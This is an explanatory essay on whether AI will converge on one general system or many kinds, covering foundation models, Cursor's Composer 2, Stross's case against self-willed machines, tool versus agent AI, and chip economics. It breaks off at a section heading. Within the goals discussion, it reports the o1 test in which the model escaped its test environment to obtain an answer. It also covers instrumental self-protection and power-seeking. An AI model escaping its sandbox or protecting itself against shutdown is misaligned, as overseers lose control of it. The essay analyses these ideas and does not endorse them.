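# Will machine intelligence take one form or many?

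## The dispute and what counts as a kind of AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that would otherwise require human thought, such as answering questions, writing programs, reading X-rays or keeping somebody company. For most of the field's history, engineers built a separate program for each job. Since about 2018, they have increasingly adapted a few very large trained networks to many different jobs. That change has given new weight to the old question of whether the machine intelligence people use will end up mostly of one kind, or of many kinds, each with its own users, as with vehicles.

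Both sides argue from what buyers want. Some forecasters expect companies to build only the most useful sort of machine, because nobody will pay for the others. The science fiction writer Charlie Stross gave an early version of this argument in *Three arguments against the singularity* (2011), where he doubted that people who had paid for a machine would want it to have motives of its own. Their opponents reply that people want very different things from machines, including entertainment, and that no single design can serve all those wants well. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) bases this on the claim that intelligence has many dimensions and that engineers must trade one against another. A middle position is that a few shared networks will underlie a great variety of products.

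In this dispute, a kind of AI is a class of systems that differs from others in its abilities, aims or behavior. A chess program and a translation program differ in ability, while two equally capable chatbots differ in behavior if one is blunt and the other flattering.

The answer depends heavily on what "useful" means. On the sensible, economic reading, a system is useful if somebody, such as a user, an employer or an advertiser, finds it worth paying for. It need not be good for society, so a program that writes convincing fraudulent emails is useful to the fraudster. Amusement counts too, so a companion system (an AI product used mainly for company, role-play or emotional attachment) is useful if people pay for it every month. Since games and company are real uses on this reading, excluding them cannot prove that only one kind of AI will survive. A strange machine that would be fascinating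 to have supports the case for many kinds only if someone will pay to make it.

### The level at which one counts

Siri, the voice assistant on Apple's phones, is a product, a thing with a name, an owner and users. In January 2026, Apple and Google jointly announced that Apple's next generation of models would be based on Google's Gemini models and would help power a new Siri (Google, 2026). Apple has since released the new Siri with iOS 27, and HotHardware's *Apple Releases iOS 27 And macOS 27 Golden Gate* credits the partnership with Google for making it far more capable than earlier versions. Gemini is the base model here, a large trained network on which many products can run. Someone who asks Siri a question and someone who asks Google's own Gemini app are using two products with a common base.

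Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) introduced the better-known name for such networks, "foundation models", in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*. They defined a foundation model as one that developers train on broad data and can then adapt to a wide range of tasks, and chose the word "foundation" because the model is unfinished by itself.

Cursor, a company that sells a code editor, offers its customers a coding model called Composer 2, which it made by adapting an existing model. For example, its engineers started with Kimi K2.5, which the Beijing firm Moonshot AI had released openly, and trained it further on a large body of data that was mostly code. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the steps. Most of the computing went into training on passages of up to about 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A shorter phase extended the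 limit to about 256,000, and a brief round of training on targeted coding tasks followed. The engineers then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. The aim was a good agent, meaning a system that pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions on the way. Composer 2 is an adapted model, meaning a base model that someone has trained further for a narrower use.

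Developers often add a layer between the model and the product, called the character, by training or instructing the model to show a stable manner and set of apparent traits. For example, a language-learning app might let the pupil choose between a strict teacher and a joking friend. Both may be the same model, given different instructions a page or two long. They meet the definition of different kinds because they behave differently, but they differ only at the level of character, and developers who had made the first could write the second in an afternoon.

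AI systems can also be grouped at levels below the base model, such as network design or learning algorithm. Bommasani and colleagues describe the field's history as a series of steps towards sameness, at levels most users never see. In the 1990s a single learning algorithm began to serve many applications. After about 2010 a single network design did, and from the end of 2018 a single trained model. By 2021 researchers were applying one design, the Transformer, to text, images, speech, protein sequences and organic molecules. Someone counting network designs would therefore find near uniformity in an industry where someone counting app names would find great variety. Neither count is a reliable guide to behaviour, because products built on the same base model may act very differently, and base models from rival firms may act much alike.

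Base models are also hard to count from outside, because products with different brand names can share one and companies don't always disclose it. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Cursor did not mention Kimi when it launched Composer 2, and confirmed the connection only after users spotted references to it.

Another question is when an adapted model becomes a new one. Regulators in the European Union needed an answer because the maker of a general-purpose model has legal duties there. The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets out a test, which is not legally binding. A company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a maker's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original training. Lee Robinson, a vice-president at Cursor, told the press that only about a quarter of the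 computing behind Composer 2 went into its base model, Kimi K2.5. If so, Cursor used about three times as much computing as the base had taken, or nine times the threshold. For Composer 2.5, which Cursor released in May 2026 on the same base, Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) puts Cursor's share at 85 percent, which is between five and six times the base's computing. On these figures, both models count as Cursor's own under the Commission's test, although both are built on Kimi K2.5.

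Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's note on the guidelines, explains that the test applies only when someone other than the original maker trains the model further. When the original maker does so, however heavily, the result counts as the same model at a later stage. That may be a reasonable way to decide who must file which documents, but it fails as a way of counting kinds, because the same training run would produce a new model at Cursor and an old one at Moonshot. The amount of computing used also doesn't show how much a model has changed, since a little further training can change its manner completely and a lot can leave it doing roughly what it did before, only better.

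### General and specialised systems

A general system is one that users can ask to do a large, open-ended range of tasks. A specialised system does a small set of tasks that its builders specified in advance. The distinction is not always obvious, because some models began as one kind and became the other.

Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, classify AI systems by how engineers build them. For a task-specific system, engineers collect examples with the right answers attached, such as loan applications and whether each borrower repaid, and train a model to reproduce the answers. They usually start again for a new task. For a general-purpose system, they train a model only to fill in missing pieces of very large amounts of text or other data. The internal representation the model forms can then be used for legal drafts,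 children's stories and computer code. Wang and colleagues still call such a model general-purpose after someone has fine-tuned it (trained it a little further) to make a single kind of prediction.

They are writing about regulation, where it makes sense to trace a model back to its origin. When the question is what people will use, it is better to classify a model by what users can ask it to do. If a bank fine-tunes a general-purpose model to score loan applications and lets it do nothing else, the product is specialised and its base model is general. These descriptions are consistent as long as one says whether one means the product or the base model. Composer 2 is harder to classify because it is a coding model, but coding covers a very wide range of work.

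Size alone does not determine what kind of AI a model is either. The Commission's rough marker for a general-purpose model is more than 10²³ arithmetic operations in training, together with the ability to generate language, or to generate images or video from text. But the trade outlet PYMNTS reports that a model trained with just as much computing falls outside the category if it can only transcribe speech, because its range is too narrow.

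A general system can serve many different wants, so people can want different things without needing different kinds of AI. A lawyer can use one assistant for a contract in the morning and for a bedtime story at night. As well as showing that people want many things, someone who expects many kinds of AI must therefore show that a single system would serve some of those wants badly enough for people to use another kind.

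### Existence, share and order of arrival

"Only useful AI will get built" can mean several things, and people who argue about it often defend one while their critics attack another.

It can be a claim about existence: machines of some other kind will never be made by anyone. This is very hard to defend. Under a copy of Stross's essay a reader who signs himself Simon objects that he could name half a dozen people who would build such a machine tomorrow if they could, "and damn the consequences", himself among them. One enthusiast with enough computing refutes the claim, at least if the machine is possible at all. (How much is enough does matter. If the machine costs billions, enthusiasm will not do.)

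The claim that machine intelligence will take one form can be a claim about share, meaning that other kinds will be used so little that they hardly count. Simon's objection does not refute this version, because practically all AI in use could be obedient even if half a dozen hobbyists had self-willed machines. Testing a claim about share requires figures on use, since a single example can neither prove nor disprove it.

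Or it can be a claim about order of arrival, that some particular kind will be the first to reach a given level of ability. The level forecasters most often have in mind is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across most cognitive work, although their definitions differ a good deal. The economist Robin Hanson raised the question of order in *Stross on Singularity*, a reply to Stross on the blog Overcoming Bias. Hanson grants that unmodified uploads, which are human minds copied into software, would probably lose out to other machines in the long run. But he observes that we can infer little from their eventual share about whether they will come before powerful hand-written AI, or how long they would dominate if they did. Likewise, the first system to reach AGI could be a research system with three hundred users inside one company, while nearly everyone else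 used something quite different.

### The effective number of kinds

Claims about share need a measure that accounts for how much each kind is used, because a plain count gives a product with ten users the same weight as one with a billion. The usual measure is the effective number of kinds, 1/(*s*₁² + *s*₂² + …), where *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on are the kinds' shares of use and add up to 1. If the shares are equal, the effective number is the plain count, so four kinds with a quarter each give 1/(4 × 0.0625), which is 4. The sum of squares is the chance that two units of use, picked at random, belong to the same kind.

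Suppose that five products have 50, 20, 10, 10 and 10 percent of all use. The squares of these shares (0.25, 0.04, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01) add up to 0.32, and 1/0.32 is about 3.1, so the market is about as varied as one with three products of equal size. Now suppose that the first four products run on one base model and the fifth runs on another. The base models' shares are 90 and 10 percent, the squares add up to 0.82, and 1/0.82 is about 1.2. The market therefore has varied products but is nearly uniform in its base models.

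The second number is lower because grouping products by base merges their shares, and merging two shares *a* and *b* adds 2*ab* to the sum of squares. Grouping can therefore only lower the effective number, provided each product runs on a single base. Some products run on several. Cursor's editor, for example, lets users pick a model from a menu. If one such product had the entire market and its users were split equally among three bases, the effective number would be 1 for products and 3 for bases.

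The measure is also barely affected by rare kinds. If one product has 90 percent of use and a hundred others have 0.1 percent each, the effective number is 1.23, hardly more than the 1.22 it would be if a single rival held the remaining 10 percent. That figure is about right for someone who cares about share, but useless for someone who wants to know how many kinds exist, since there are 101.

Anyone counting kinds of AI still has two choices to make. The first is whether to measure shares in hours, requests or money. These can give quite different answers, since a companion system may be used for hours each evening for a small fee, while a coding agent may earn a great deal in minutes. The second is which systems to treat as separate. Five assistants with equal shares still count as five even if they answer every question in the same way, so someone has to check separately whether they differ.

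### Where the three views part

The one-form view is that most machine intelligence in use will be of a single kind. People hold it for two independent reasons. Some, like Stross, think buyers will refuse machines with wills of their own. Others think one general system will become good enough at everything to leave the specialised ones without customers. The many-kinds view is that varied demand will sustain many kinds, each with real use. The shared-base view is that there will be few base models and many products built on them because, as *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) explains, base models take such immense resources that they pay only if people use them repeatedly.

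Holders of the first two views disagree about how much a user loses by choosing the general system over one made for the job, and whether that loss is ever large enough to justify the fixed cost of a separate system, which is the cost of creating it regardless of how many people use it. They also disagree about how much time and money people will spend on entertainment and companionship, where tastes probably differ most.

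The shared-base view shifts the argument to how deep the differences go. Its holders can agree with the many-kinds side that products vary and with the one-form side that they are uniform underneath. But they must eventually say whether products built on one base really differ in ability, aims and behaviour. Bommasani and colleagues give some reason to doubt that they do, since every adapted model inherits the defects of its base. Cursor's figures support the opposite view, if three quarters of the computing that goes into a finished model can come from the firm that adapted it. In the imaginary market of five products, the answer determines whether there are about three kinds of AI or hardly more than one.

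## The case that only useful machines without wills of their own will be built

Stross published *Three arguments against the singularity* on his blog in June 2011, and Boing Boing's *Skeptical take on Singularity* (2011) excerpted it on June 22. The singularity is the idea that a machine as intelligent as a person would design a better one, which would design a better one still, until people could no longer follow what was happening. Much of this happens in Stross's novel *Accelerando*, and he was tired of letters from readers who assumed he believed in it. He admitted he couldn't prove the believers wrong and offered guesses about what is likely. His guess about AI rests largely on what people will pay for.

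### Stross's argument

One can set the argument out as five premises:

1. A machine of human-level intelligence takes a lot of time and effort to develop, and whoever pays for it wants a return in the form of work.
2. Human intelligence grew out of human bodies, and evolution kept it because it helped people survive. Much of what comes with it, such as sleep, laziness, unstable moods and private motives, earns a machine's owner nothing.
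3. A conscious machine would bring moral and legal burdens. Switching it off might be murder, and governments might restrict such work as they restrict research on human embryos.
4. A machine can do the work people want, including understanding speech and taking hints, without being conscious or having a will.
5. Builders leave out whatever costs them something and earns them nothing.

It follows that builders will leave out the will, and probably consciousness too. People will be surrounded by attentive machines with what Stross calls "the intelligence of the serving hand rather than the commanding brain". No machine will start runaway self-improvement, because none will want to.

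Stross makes most of these points outright, but he more or less takes for granted that a machine can do the work without a will. His examples make it look obvious. He doesn't want his car to argue about where they are going, his robot housekeeper to spend its time watching sport on television, or an abandoned software project to sue him for maintenance.

He also has a fallback in case consciousness turns out to be hard to avoid. It comes from another novelist, Karl Schroeder, and Stross used it in his own novel *Rule 34*. Some people with brain damage locate their sense of self in an object outside their bodies, which suggests that a self need not belong to the body that produces it. Engineers might therefore point a machine's sense of self at its owner. The machine would experience the owner's needs as its own, and would be no more likely to go off and improve itself than the owner's right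 hand. (Readers were quick to spoil the comparison. Stross had said that such a machine would no more turn on its owner than people shoot themselves in the head, and one reader pointed out that suicide is not uncommon.)

In the discussion under the essay, Stross said that consciousness might arise without evolution, but he thought it was not worth having. On his account, it lets a creature monitor its own behaviour and make sense of it afterwards, which uses a lot of resources and seldom helps with decisions. He compared a humanlike AI to an aircraft with flapping wings and a human being for an engine, which would be a neat trick but no way to carry 400 passengers across the Pacific. The novelist Bruce Sterling made a similar commercial point when he wrote on the website Edge that "a Singularity has no business model".

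This is a limited version of the one-form view. If Stross is right, machines will be alike in having no aims of their own, but they could still differ in their abilities and characters. A self-driving car and a laundry robot can both be perfectly obedient and have almost nothing else in common, so the world could contain thousands of kinds of AI.

### The replies of 2011

Hanson accepted much of this. In his reply on Overcoming Bias, he says that most thoughtful believers in a singularity would probably expect engineers to make hand-written AI solicitous and free of human failings where they can. But he objects that we can infer little from this about when AI will arrive, how fast it will improve, how local the improvement will be, or how fast the world economy will grow as a result. He seems to be right. A machine that wants nothing for itself could still be a better chemist than any human,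 and an economy with a million such chemists might grow very fast.

Stross's argument about speed is that a machine without ambition won't set about improving itself. But its owner may be ambitious, and can presumably tell it to work on its successor. One of Stross's readers also observed that people would want to raise their own intelligence even if their machines did not.

The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies published a summary of the wider debate. Michael Anissimov of the Singularity Institute, which campaigned for research on safe superhuman AI, and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel replied that general intelligence does not have to arise or work the way it does in people. Anissimov asked whether engineers had needed to copy birds to achieve flight or horses to make cars. Alex Knapp, a technology writer for Forbes, sided with Stross. He thought that even a machine with human-level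 ability would not be independent or self-motivated, and would not be well-rounded enough to improve itself explosively.

Anissimov's comparison counts against the inference that human-level AI is unlikely because nobody wants a machine that is like a human being. It doesn't weaken the claim that the machines we build will have no wills of their own. The car replaced the horse without having a will as the horse did, and Stross was predicting roughly the same for AI.

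Simon, the reader, would build a self-willed machine tomorrow if he could, and others expected scientists to make one simply to learn what volition and consciousness are. Stross allowed for exceptions in academic research, but he expected ethical rules to tighten as researchers approached anything recognisably human, and he saw no profit in getting round them.

Ethical burdens could plausibly deter a university laboratory, but they are less likely to deter a company. One reader imagined the owner of a very lucrative AI inviting critics to picket his skyscraper while he produced a dozen studies proving that it was not conscious. When a reader suggested that builders would ignore the ethics, Stross answered that other people would hold them accountable. Perhaps they would, but so far the law treats software as property, and an owner who switches it off owes it nothing. The burdens that are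 supposed to deter builders depend on laws that have not yet been passed.

Another reply is that machines without wills couldn't do all useful work, because some tasks require a conscious mind. A reader who called this the traditional objection gave understanding language, taking hints, driving a car and playing chess as examples. He doubted it himself, because by 2011 programs could already do about half of these without any apparent consciousness. Machines now do all four. A few serious people think the ones that converse might be conscious, but hardly anyone thinks chess programs are, so the fact that a task seems to require consciousness is weak evidence that it does.

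Another reader raised a subtler version of the worry about Schroeder's idea. Some biologists think people became self-aware as a by-product of learning to guess what others were thinking. A servant that anticipates its owner's wishes has to be extremely good at modelling a mind, and might end up modelling its own. This is speculative, and even if it happens it may not matter much, because a machine can represent itself without wanting anything, as a satellite navigation device does when it tracks its own position.

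Readers also discussed what people want, and on this point Stross's argument was weaker. One reader thought the whole argument failed because human desires are so diverse. Another wanted his robot housekeeper to watch some sport so that they would have something to banter about. An engineer who was sure that nobody wanted sentient machines made a possible exception for video game opponents, which ought to behave realistically.

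Stross then conceded part of the point. When somebody wrote that human-level intelligence would be useless in a sex robot or a conversation program, he disagreed. He thought the machine would be better if it could work out its partner's state of mind, including desires the partner wouldn't admit to, and that an emotionally satisfying companion might even endanger the human species.

Understanding somebody's desires is not the same as having desires. But a machine with no preferences makes a dull companion, and one that doesn't mind losing makes a poor opponent. If amusement counts as a use, some buyers will pay for a machine with a will, or at least a convincing imitation of one, and most of them probably won't ask which they have.

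### Whether useful work requires goals

Stross argues that builders will not give a machine "motivations of its own", and the strength of the argument depends on what that phrase covers. Suppose that a company tells a machine to reduce its electricity bill. The machine might decide by itself to compare tariffs, reschedule the heavy equipment and write to the supplier. It might also, in principle, want to go on existing for its own sake. Stross's argument is strong against that last desire, because no customer would pay for it. But the argument doesn't rule out a machine that takes a goal from its owner and works out how to reach it, since such a machine is very useful, and it is by definition an agent.

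Serving an owner and protecting oneself are harder to separate than the example suggests. A machine that has been switched off or has broken down can't reduce anybody's bill, so its job alone gives it a reason to protect itself. Its owner may find this hard to distinguish from a wish to survive. Stross's ideal servant would have to look after itself to some extent to be reliable.

People might get the same benefits from machines that pursue no goals, usually called tool AIs. A tool AI classifies, predicts or recommends, and a person decides what to do. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that this arrangement is unstable because agents will beat tools in two ways.

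The first advantage comes from acting without approval. If a person must read and approve every step, the system works only as fast as that person. A programmer who has to confirm each of three hundred small changes, for example, might save little time over making them by hand. A competitor who skips the approval gets more done for less money.

The other advantage, and the more original part of the essay, is in intelligence itself. To learn, a system has to choose which examples to study, how long to think about a problem, when to look something up and what experiment to run next. Gwern treats all these choices as actions, which a machine can learn to choose well by the same methods that teach it to act in the world. In this sense, the essay argues, all problems are reinforcement-learning problems. If this is right, forbidding a system to choose actions makes it think less well as well as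 work more slowly.

This probably overstates the case. Large language models get much of their ability from learning to predict enormous amounts of text that others collected, and they make no choices during that process. The result can be seen as a powerful passive predictor directed by a comparatively modest agent. Composer 2 fits this description fairly well, since reinforcement learning came last in its training.

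But this objection applies only to the claim about intelligence, not to the claim about acting. It also shows how little a tool differs from an agent in practice. OpenAI began to let outside programmers use its language model GPT-3 in June 2020, and apparently within weeks one of them had connected it to a command line and tried to make it run by itself.

A shorter essay, *Tools want to become agents*, argues for the same conclusion by logic. If someone asks a tool AI for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources available, one of those resources is the AI itself. It may be cleverer than anything else its owner has, so the best plan may be to let the AI carry out the plan. The essay calls this a somewhat weaker argument, and its title is misleading, since the tool needn't want anything. The tool answers a question honestly and the owner still has to act on the answer, though an owner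 who asked for the best plan might well do so.

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith is more careful. In the section on incentives in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), he considers highly capable systems that make and carry out plans using a model of the world, and whose model is good enough to represent what they would gain from power over people. He sees several reasons why people might build them:

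- Planning of this sort is useful for a great many tasks.
- Given the available techniques, it may be easier to train one general planner and then teach it a job than to build a machine for the job alone.
- Planning may emerge in a sophisticated system even though nobody set out to put it there.

Carlsmith put the probability of strong incentives to build such systems at 80 percent, assuming they become possible and affordable by 2070. He took seriously the possibility that narrower systems, working together, would give people most of what they want instead.

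The last of his reasons is the most serious problem for Stross's argument, because builders may be unable to leave planning out if it arises without their intending it. If planning were merely useful, builders who disliked it could leave it out and accept a less useful machine.

The agents on sale in 2026 show at least that there is demand for AI that pursues goals. Cursor wanted Composer 2 to be a good agent because programmers will pay to hand over a task and get back finished work. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that companies make their systems agentic because it makes business sense and users want it. Sterling may be right that a singularity has no business model, but companies can make money by selling systems that pursue goals.

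Customers, though, buy machines to pursue the customers' goals. A coding agent that put off work because it preferred chess would soon lose its users. On this point the market looks much as Stross predicted. If he was wrong, it was in treating "volitional" as a single feature that builders could include or omit, when buyers turned out to want much of it and reject the rest.

It remains to ask whether builders can deliver the one part without the other. Stross's premise that they leave out what earns nothing is about what they want, and his conclusion is about what they get. In 2011 it was natural to think of a program as something people write line by line, so that a motive would be there only if somebody had put it in. Engineers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, and they get whatever habits happen to lead to success. (Even in the older sort of program, nobody wanted the bugs.)

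*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that engineers can't get docile tools just by wanting them, and that systems become more driven as training makes them more effective. Its best-known example is a 2024 security test of OpenAI's o1 model. The server that o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model found a way out of its test environment and started a new copy of the server with a command that gave it the answer it was looking for.

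Testers had told o1 to get the answer, and it did so by a route nobody had foreseen. That is a serious security problem, but the model was pursuing the goal it had been given, not private motives of its own. The book argues from such cases to a much worse outcome, in which superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Its prediction that training for harder tasks will make systems still more driven could be true, but the test of o1 supports it only a little.

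If machines with aims of their own do appear, those aims will most likely be defects in agents that people bought for some ordinary purpose, and companies will try to train them away. Nearly all machine intelligence in use could still consist of agents working on somebody else's goals, so Stross's view holds up fairly well as a claim about share of use. But the defects weaken his claim that people run no risk of disaster unless they harbour self-destructive impulses.

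### From prediction to recommendation

Later writers have turned much of Stross's prediction into a recommendation that people build only servants. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued for this in "What Can We Do?", his contribution to the collection *Possible Minds* (2019). He thought the world already had plenty of conscious agents and needed intelligent tools from AI instead. These tools should have no rights and no feelings that a clumsy user could hurt.

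While Stross's conscious machine was a nuisance to its owner, Dennett worried more about the other people who would have to deal with such a machine. People can rely on each other's promises partly because people are vulnerable. They can lose their money, freedom or good name, and they die. A machine that its makers can copy and restore has much less to lose. Dennett doubted that anyone could hold such a machine to a contract, and he did not see how anyone could punish it. He did not think such agents were impossible, so he thought it worth advising against them.

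He also objected to companies adding humanlike touches to systems that are nothing like a person inside. He considered this a kind of false advertising, because it encourages users to think a machine understands more than it does. He favoured requiring companies to disclose their systems' weaknesses, much as drug manufacturers must list side effects.

Mustafa Suleyman, writing as chief executive of Microsoft AI, made a similar case in *We must build AI for people; not to be a person* (2025). He thought that developers could build "seemingly conscious AI", which shows all the outward signs of consciousness whether or not it has any, within two or three years, largely with existing techniques. He found no evidence that current systems are conscious, but he feared that many people would come to believe it anyway, grow attached to the machines, and campaign for their rights and even their citizenship.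 He wanted companies to make AI as useful as possible while keeping the signs of consciousness to a minimum.

This recommendation amounts to adopting Stross's serving hand as company policy. But Stross thought no policy would be necessary, because nobody would pay for a machine with a will of its own. Suleyman says that seemingly conscious AI will not arise by accident and that people will engineer it, and a warning against it makes little sense unless some people have a reason to build it. The recommendation is therefore, if anything, evidence against Stross's prediction.

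Suleyman's ingredients for such a system also show how hard the line would be to draw. They include fluent language, an empathetic personality, a long memory, claims to have experiences, a sense of self, some form of inner motivation, the ability to set goals and plan, and a degree of autonomy. Anyone who buys an agent to do a week's work wants the memory, the planning and the autonomy. A developer can leave out the claims to have feelings, which are part of the character and don't help the agent do its work. But customers of companion systems are paying in large part for the personality and the professed feelings.

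## The case that one general system will displace the rest

If Stross is right, there could still be thousands of kinds of AI, all of them obedient. Another argument for the one-form view is that most of these will disappear, because a single general system will become so good at everything that hardly anybody will pay for a separate translator, tutor or legal assistant. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, comes close to stating this as a company goal. 卜 reports in *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型* that Brockman told an interviewer OpenAI did not want to do two things and would build one AGI, as one system on one body of technology.

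One general system might displace the rest for several reasons. Skills learned on one task may help with others, and methods that use more computation may keep overtaking hand-built expertise. A system with many users may earn more and so improve faster. Companies short of chips may save them for whatever earns the most. People often treat these claims as a single argument, but they support rather different conclusions.

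### Skills that carry over

Transfer occurs when learning one task makes a system better at another, as knowing Spanish helps a person learn Italian. A network that learns to predict text from recipes, court judgments and computer programs has to keep track of who did what to whom in all of them, and what it learns about this from one kind of text helps with the others. If transfer is strong, a system trained only on its own task misses everything the other tasks would have taught it, and it misses the most where examples are scarce. Somebody building a translator for a language with forty published books has very little to train it on, while a general system can already draw on the grammar of many other languages.

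A proper test would train one model on contracts alone and another on the same contracts plus many computer programs, then compare how well they read contracts. Much of what companies say about generality is weaker evidence than this. In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* (Kantrowitz), Brockman says that speech, images and text, including science, coding and personal health, all fit in "one technological envelope". The image generator in ChatGPT, for example, has the same architecture as OpenAI's text models, although it learns from different data. This is a company's account of its own strategy, and it is mostly about shared engineering. Having one team maintain one set of tools saves money, but a model may learn both to draw pictures and to read contracts without the drawing improving its reading of contracts.

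Cursor's choice of a general base, Kimi K2.5, for its coding model is perhaps better evidence, because the company could have trained a model on code from the beginning. General training was apparently useful even to a company that cared only about programming. But this only partly supports the one-form view, because Cursor benefited from transfer and still ended up with its own model. Transfer gives everybody a reason to begin with a general base, but it makes separate products pointless only if the general model gets so good that further training for a narrow job adds nothing anyone would pay for.

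### Computation against expertise

The classic statement of the second mechanism is a two-page essay by Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argues that seventy years of research have favoured general methods that make use of computation, by a large margin. He gives four examples:

- In chess, the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search through possible moves. Most researchers in the field had been trying to build in human understanding of the game, and they were dismayed.
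- In Go the same thing happened twenty years later, with the addition that programs learned by playing against themselves.
- In speech recognition, DARPA, the American defence research agency, sponsored a competition in the 1970s. Entries that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract lost to statistical ones that did much more computing.
- In computer vision, researchers first wrote programs to look for edges and simple shapes. They have since discarded these for neural networks that learn what to look for.

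Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper, while researchers plan as if they will always have the amount they have now. Building in human knowledge is satisfying and helps at first, but the gains level off. A method that benefits from more computation keeps improving as more becomes available each year. He names search and learning as the two methods that seem to keep improving this way without limit.

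Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" is about methods, and people who cite it as an argument for a single general system are stretching it. In each of its examples, a general method won within one field, and the winner was usually a specialised system. The program that beat Kasparov, for instance, could only play chess and ran on hardware built for that purpose. One could accept the whole essay and still expect many specialised products, all trained in the same way. The argument for a single system also requires transfer, where training on one task improves performance on others. If broad training improves each separate skill, the best use of more computation is to train a broader model.

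Brockman has given a more recent example that bears more directly on products. During 2026, OpenAI's staff wrote "skills" for their models, instructions showing the right way to do things inside the company. He reports that some of these made the results worse with Astra, the model OpenAI released in September, because it could find better ways of working than the ones staff had prescribed. He compared the skills to training wheels. Written instructions are the easiest way to fit a general model to a particular job, so if they become useless, one source of variety disappears. However, Brockman told this story just before a product launch and gave no figures. His example also concerns instructions about how to do the work, not rules that a firm has chosen, such as requiring two signatures for expenses above $200. A more capable model would still need to be given those rules.

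The economist Brad DeLong accepts that Sutton's lesson keeps proving right, but in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST* (2025) he asks which problems it covers, and what people should do about problems that are not much like search and learning. All of Sutton's examples have a right answer or a winner, which makes it possible to measure whether a machine is improving. A funeral speech has no right answer or winner. More computation may well produce better funeral speeches, but it is much less obvious that it will produce one best way of giving them.

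### Users, revenue and the pace of improvement

The history of computer chips is the best-documented case of a general product driving out specialized ones, and later losing ground to them again. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2018) begins in 1969, when the Japanese company Busicom asked Intel for a calculator chip. Instead of a chip that could only calculate, Intel made a general processor that customers could program to work as a calculator or to do something else. Sales funded better chips, which attracted new kinds of customers, whose purchases funded further improvements.

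This cycle doesn't start for every general product. In the 1910s, Hamilton-Beach sold a universal home motor for $11.50 that could drive a variety of household appliances, at a time when a sewing machine with its own motor cost $35. The universal motor might have become the standard, but powerful motors stayed expensive and cheap ones stayed weak, so manufacturers built a suitable motor into each appliance. A modern blender has 350 times the power of a hand-held fan. Thompson and Spanuth think the main difference between motors and chips was how fast performance per dollar improved.

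They turn this into a break-even calculation. A special chip is faster at the start but costs more, because fewer buyers share the cost of designing it. For the price of one special chip, a customer could buy several general chips, one after another, each better than the last. The special chip is worth buying if it is faster than the general ones are on average over that whole period. If general chips improve at a yearly rate *g*, and the money would last for *T* years, the special chip must start out faster by a factor of at least

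((1 + *g*)ᵀ − 1) / (*T* × ln(1 + *g*)).

They estimate that any chip costs about $50 to produce, that a general chip carries about another $50 of fixed cost, that customers replace general chips every four years, and that a special chip costs $30 million to create. If a company makes 167,000 special chips, each carries about $180 of fixed cost and costs $230 in total, compared with $100 for a general chip. The same money would buy 2.3 general chips, enough for about nine years. If general chips improve by 48 percent a year, their average performance over that time is about ten times the starting level, so a special chip that starts out ten times as fast only breaks even. At 8 percent a year, the average is only about one and a half times the starting level, and the same special chip gives much more performance for the money.

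| Special chip's lead at the start | Chips needed if general chips improve 48% a year | Chips needed if they improve 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 83,000 | 15,000 |
| 10 times | 167,000 | 27,000 |
| 2 times | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |

The two rates are American government estimates for 2000–2004 and 2008–2013. As general chips improved more slowly, specialised ones came back. In 2013, Google worked out that it would need twice as many data centres if people used voice search for three minutes a day, so it designed a chip that could only run neural networks. Only a handful of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers used specialised processors before 2010, but the share of new entries that use them has since climbed steeply. Every customer who switches also takes away money that would have paid for better general chips, which can slow their improvement further and lead more customers to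 leave.

The figures in the right-hand column probably make special chips look better than they are. With 27,000 chips, the formula implies that the customer runs each one for about 46 years, and nobody keeps a processor that long. Using realistic lifetimes would raise the thresholds but would not change the direction of the effect.

The calculation implies that specialised AI models will struggle while general ones are improving fast. A company that builds a model for insurance claims has to beat both today's general models and those released before it recovers its investment. A tenfold lead lasts about six years against a rival that improves by 48 percent a year, and about thirty years against one that improves by 8 percent. The same reasoning implies that specialised models will return if general ones start improving more slowly. This argument therefore supports the one-form view only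 while progress is fast, and those who rely on it should say how long they expect that to last.

Models differ from chips in two ways that weaken the prediction. First, adapting an existing model can be very cheap. In the formula, the number of chips needed is proportional to the fixed cost, so if specialising cost $30,000 instead of $30 million, 167 sales would be enough, rather than the 167,000 in the table. Second, a company can adapt the next base model when it comes out and so share in the general progress, whereas the owner of an old chip is stuck with it. The prediction is therefore strongest for specialised models trained from scratch.

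Switching between AI models is also easier than switching between chips. Thompson and Spanuth put the cost of rewriting software for a new chip at $11 a line, which keeps customers on their current chips. People instruct AI models in ordinary language and can often give the same request to another model, so specialised models could quickly lose users and win them back.

It is also less clear in AI that the system with the most users earns the most. DT Next's *High-wire act* reports that in spring 2026 more than 900 million people regularly used ChatGPT, and OpenAI was earning at a rate of $24 billion a year. Anthropic, which relies heavily on coding tools, had passed $30 billion. By August OpenAI's rate was about $40 billion and Anthropic's was more than $65 billion, according to 爱范儿's *OpenAI 的中场战事* (2026), a summary of a TIME cover story. The same summary reports that OpenAI admitted ChatGPT's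 explosive growth had led it to neglect programmers and businesses. Money drives the cycle, and a few million programmers with company budgets can supply more of it than a much larger number of people asking for recipes. But the coding tools run on general models, so the programmers' money also improves those models for other uses.

### Who gets the chips

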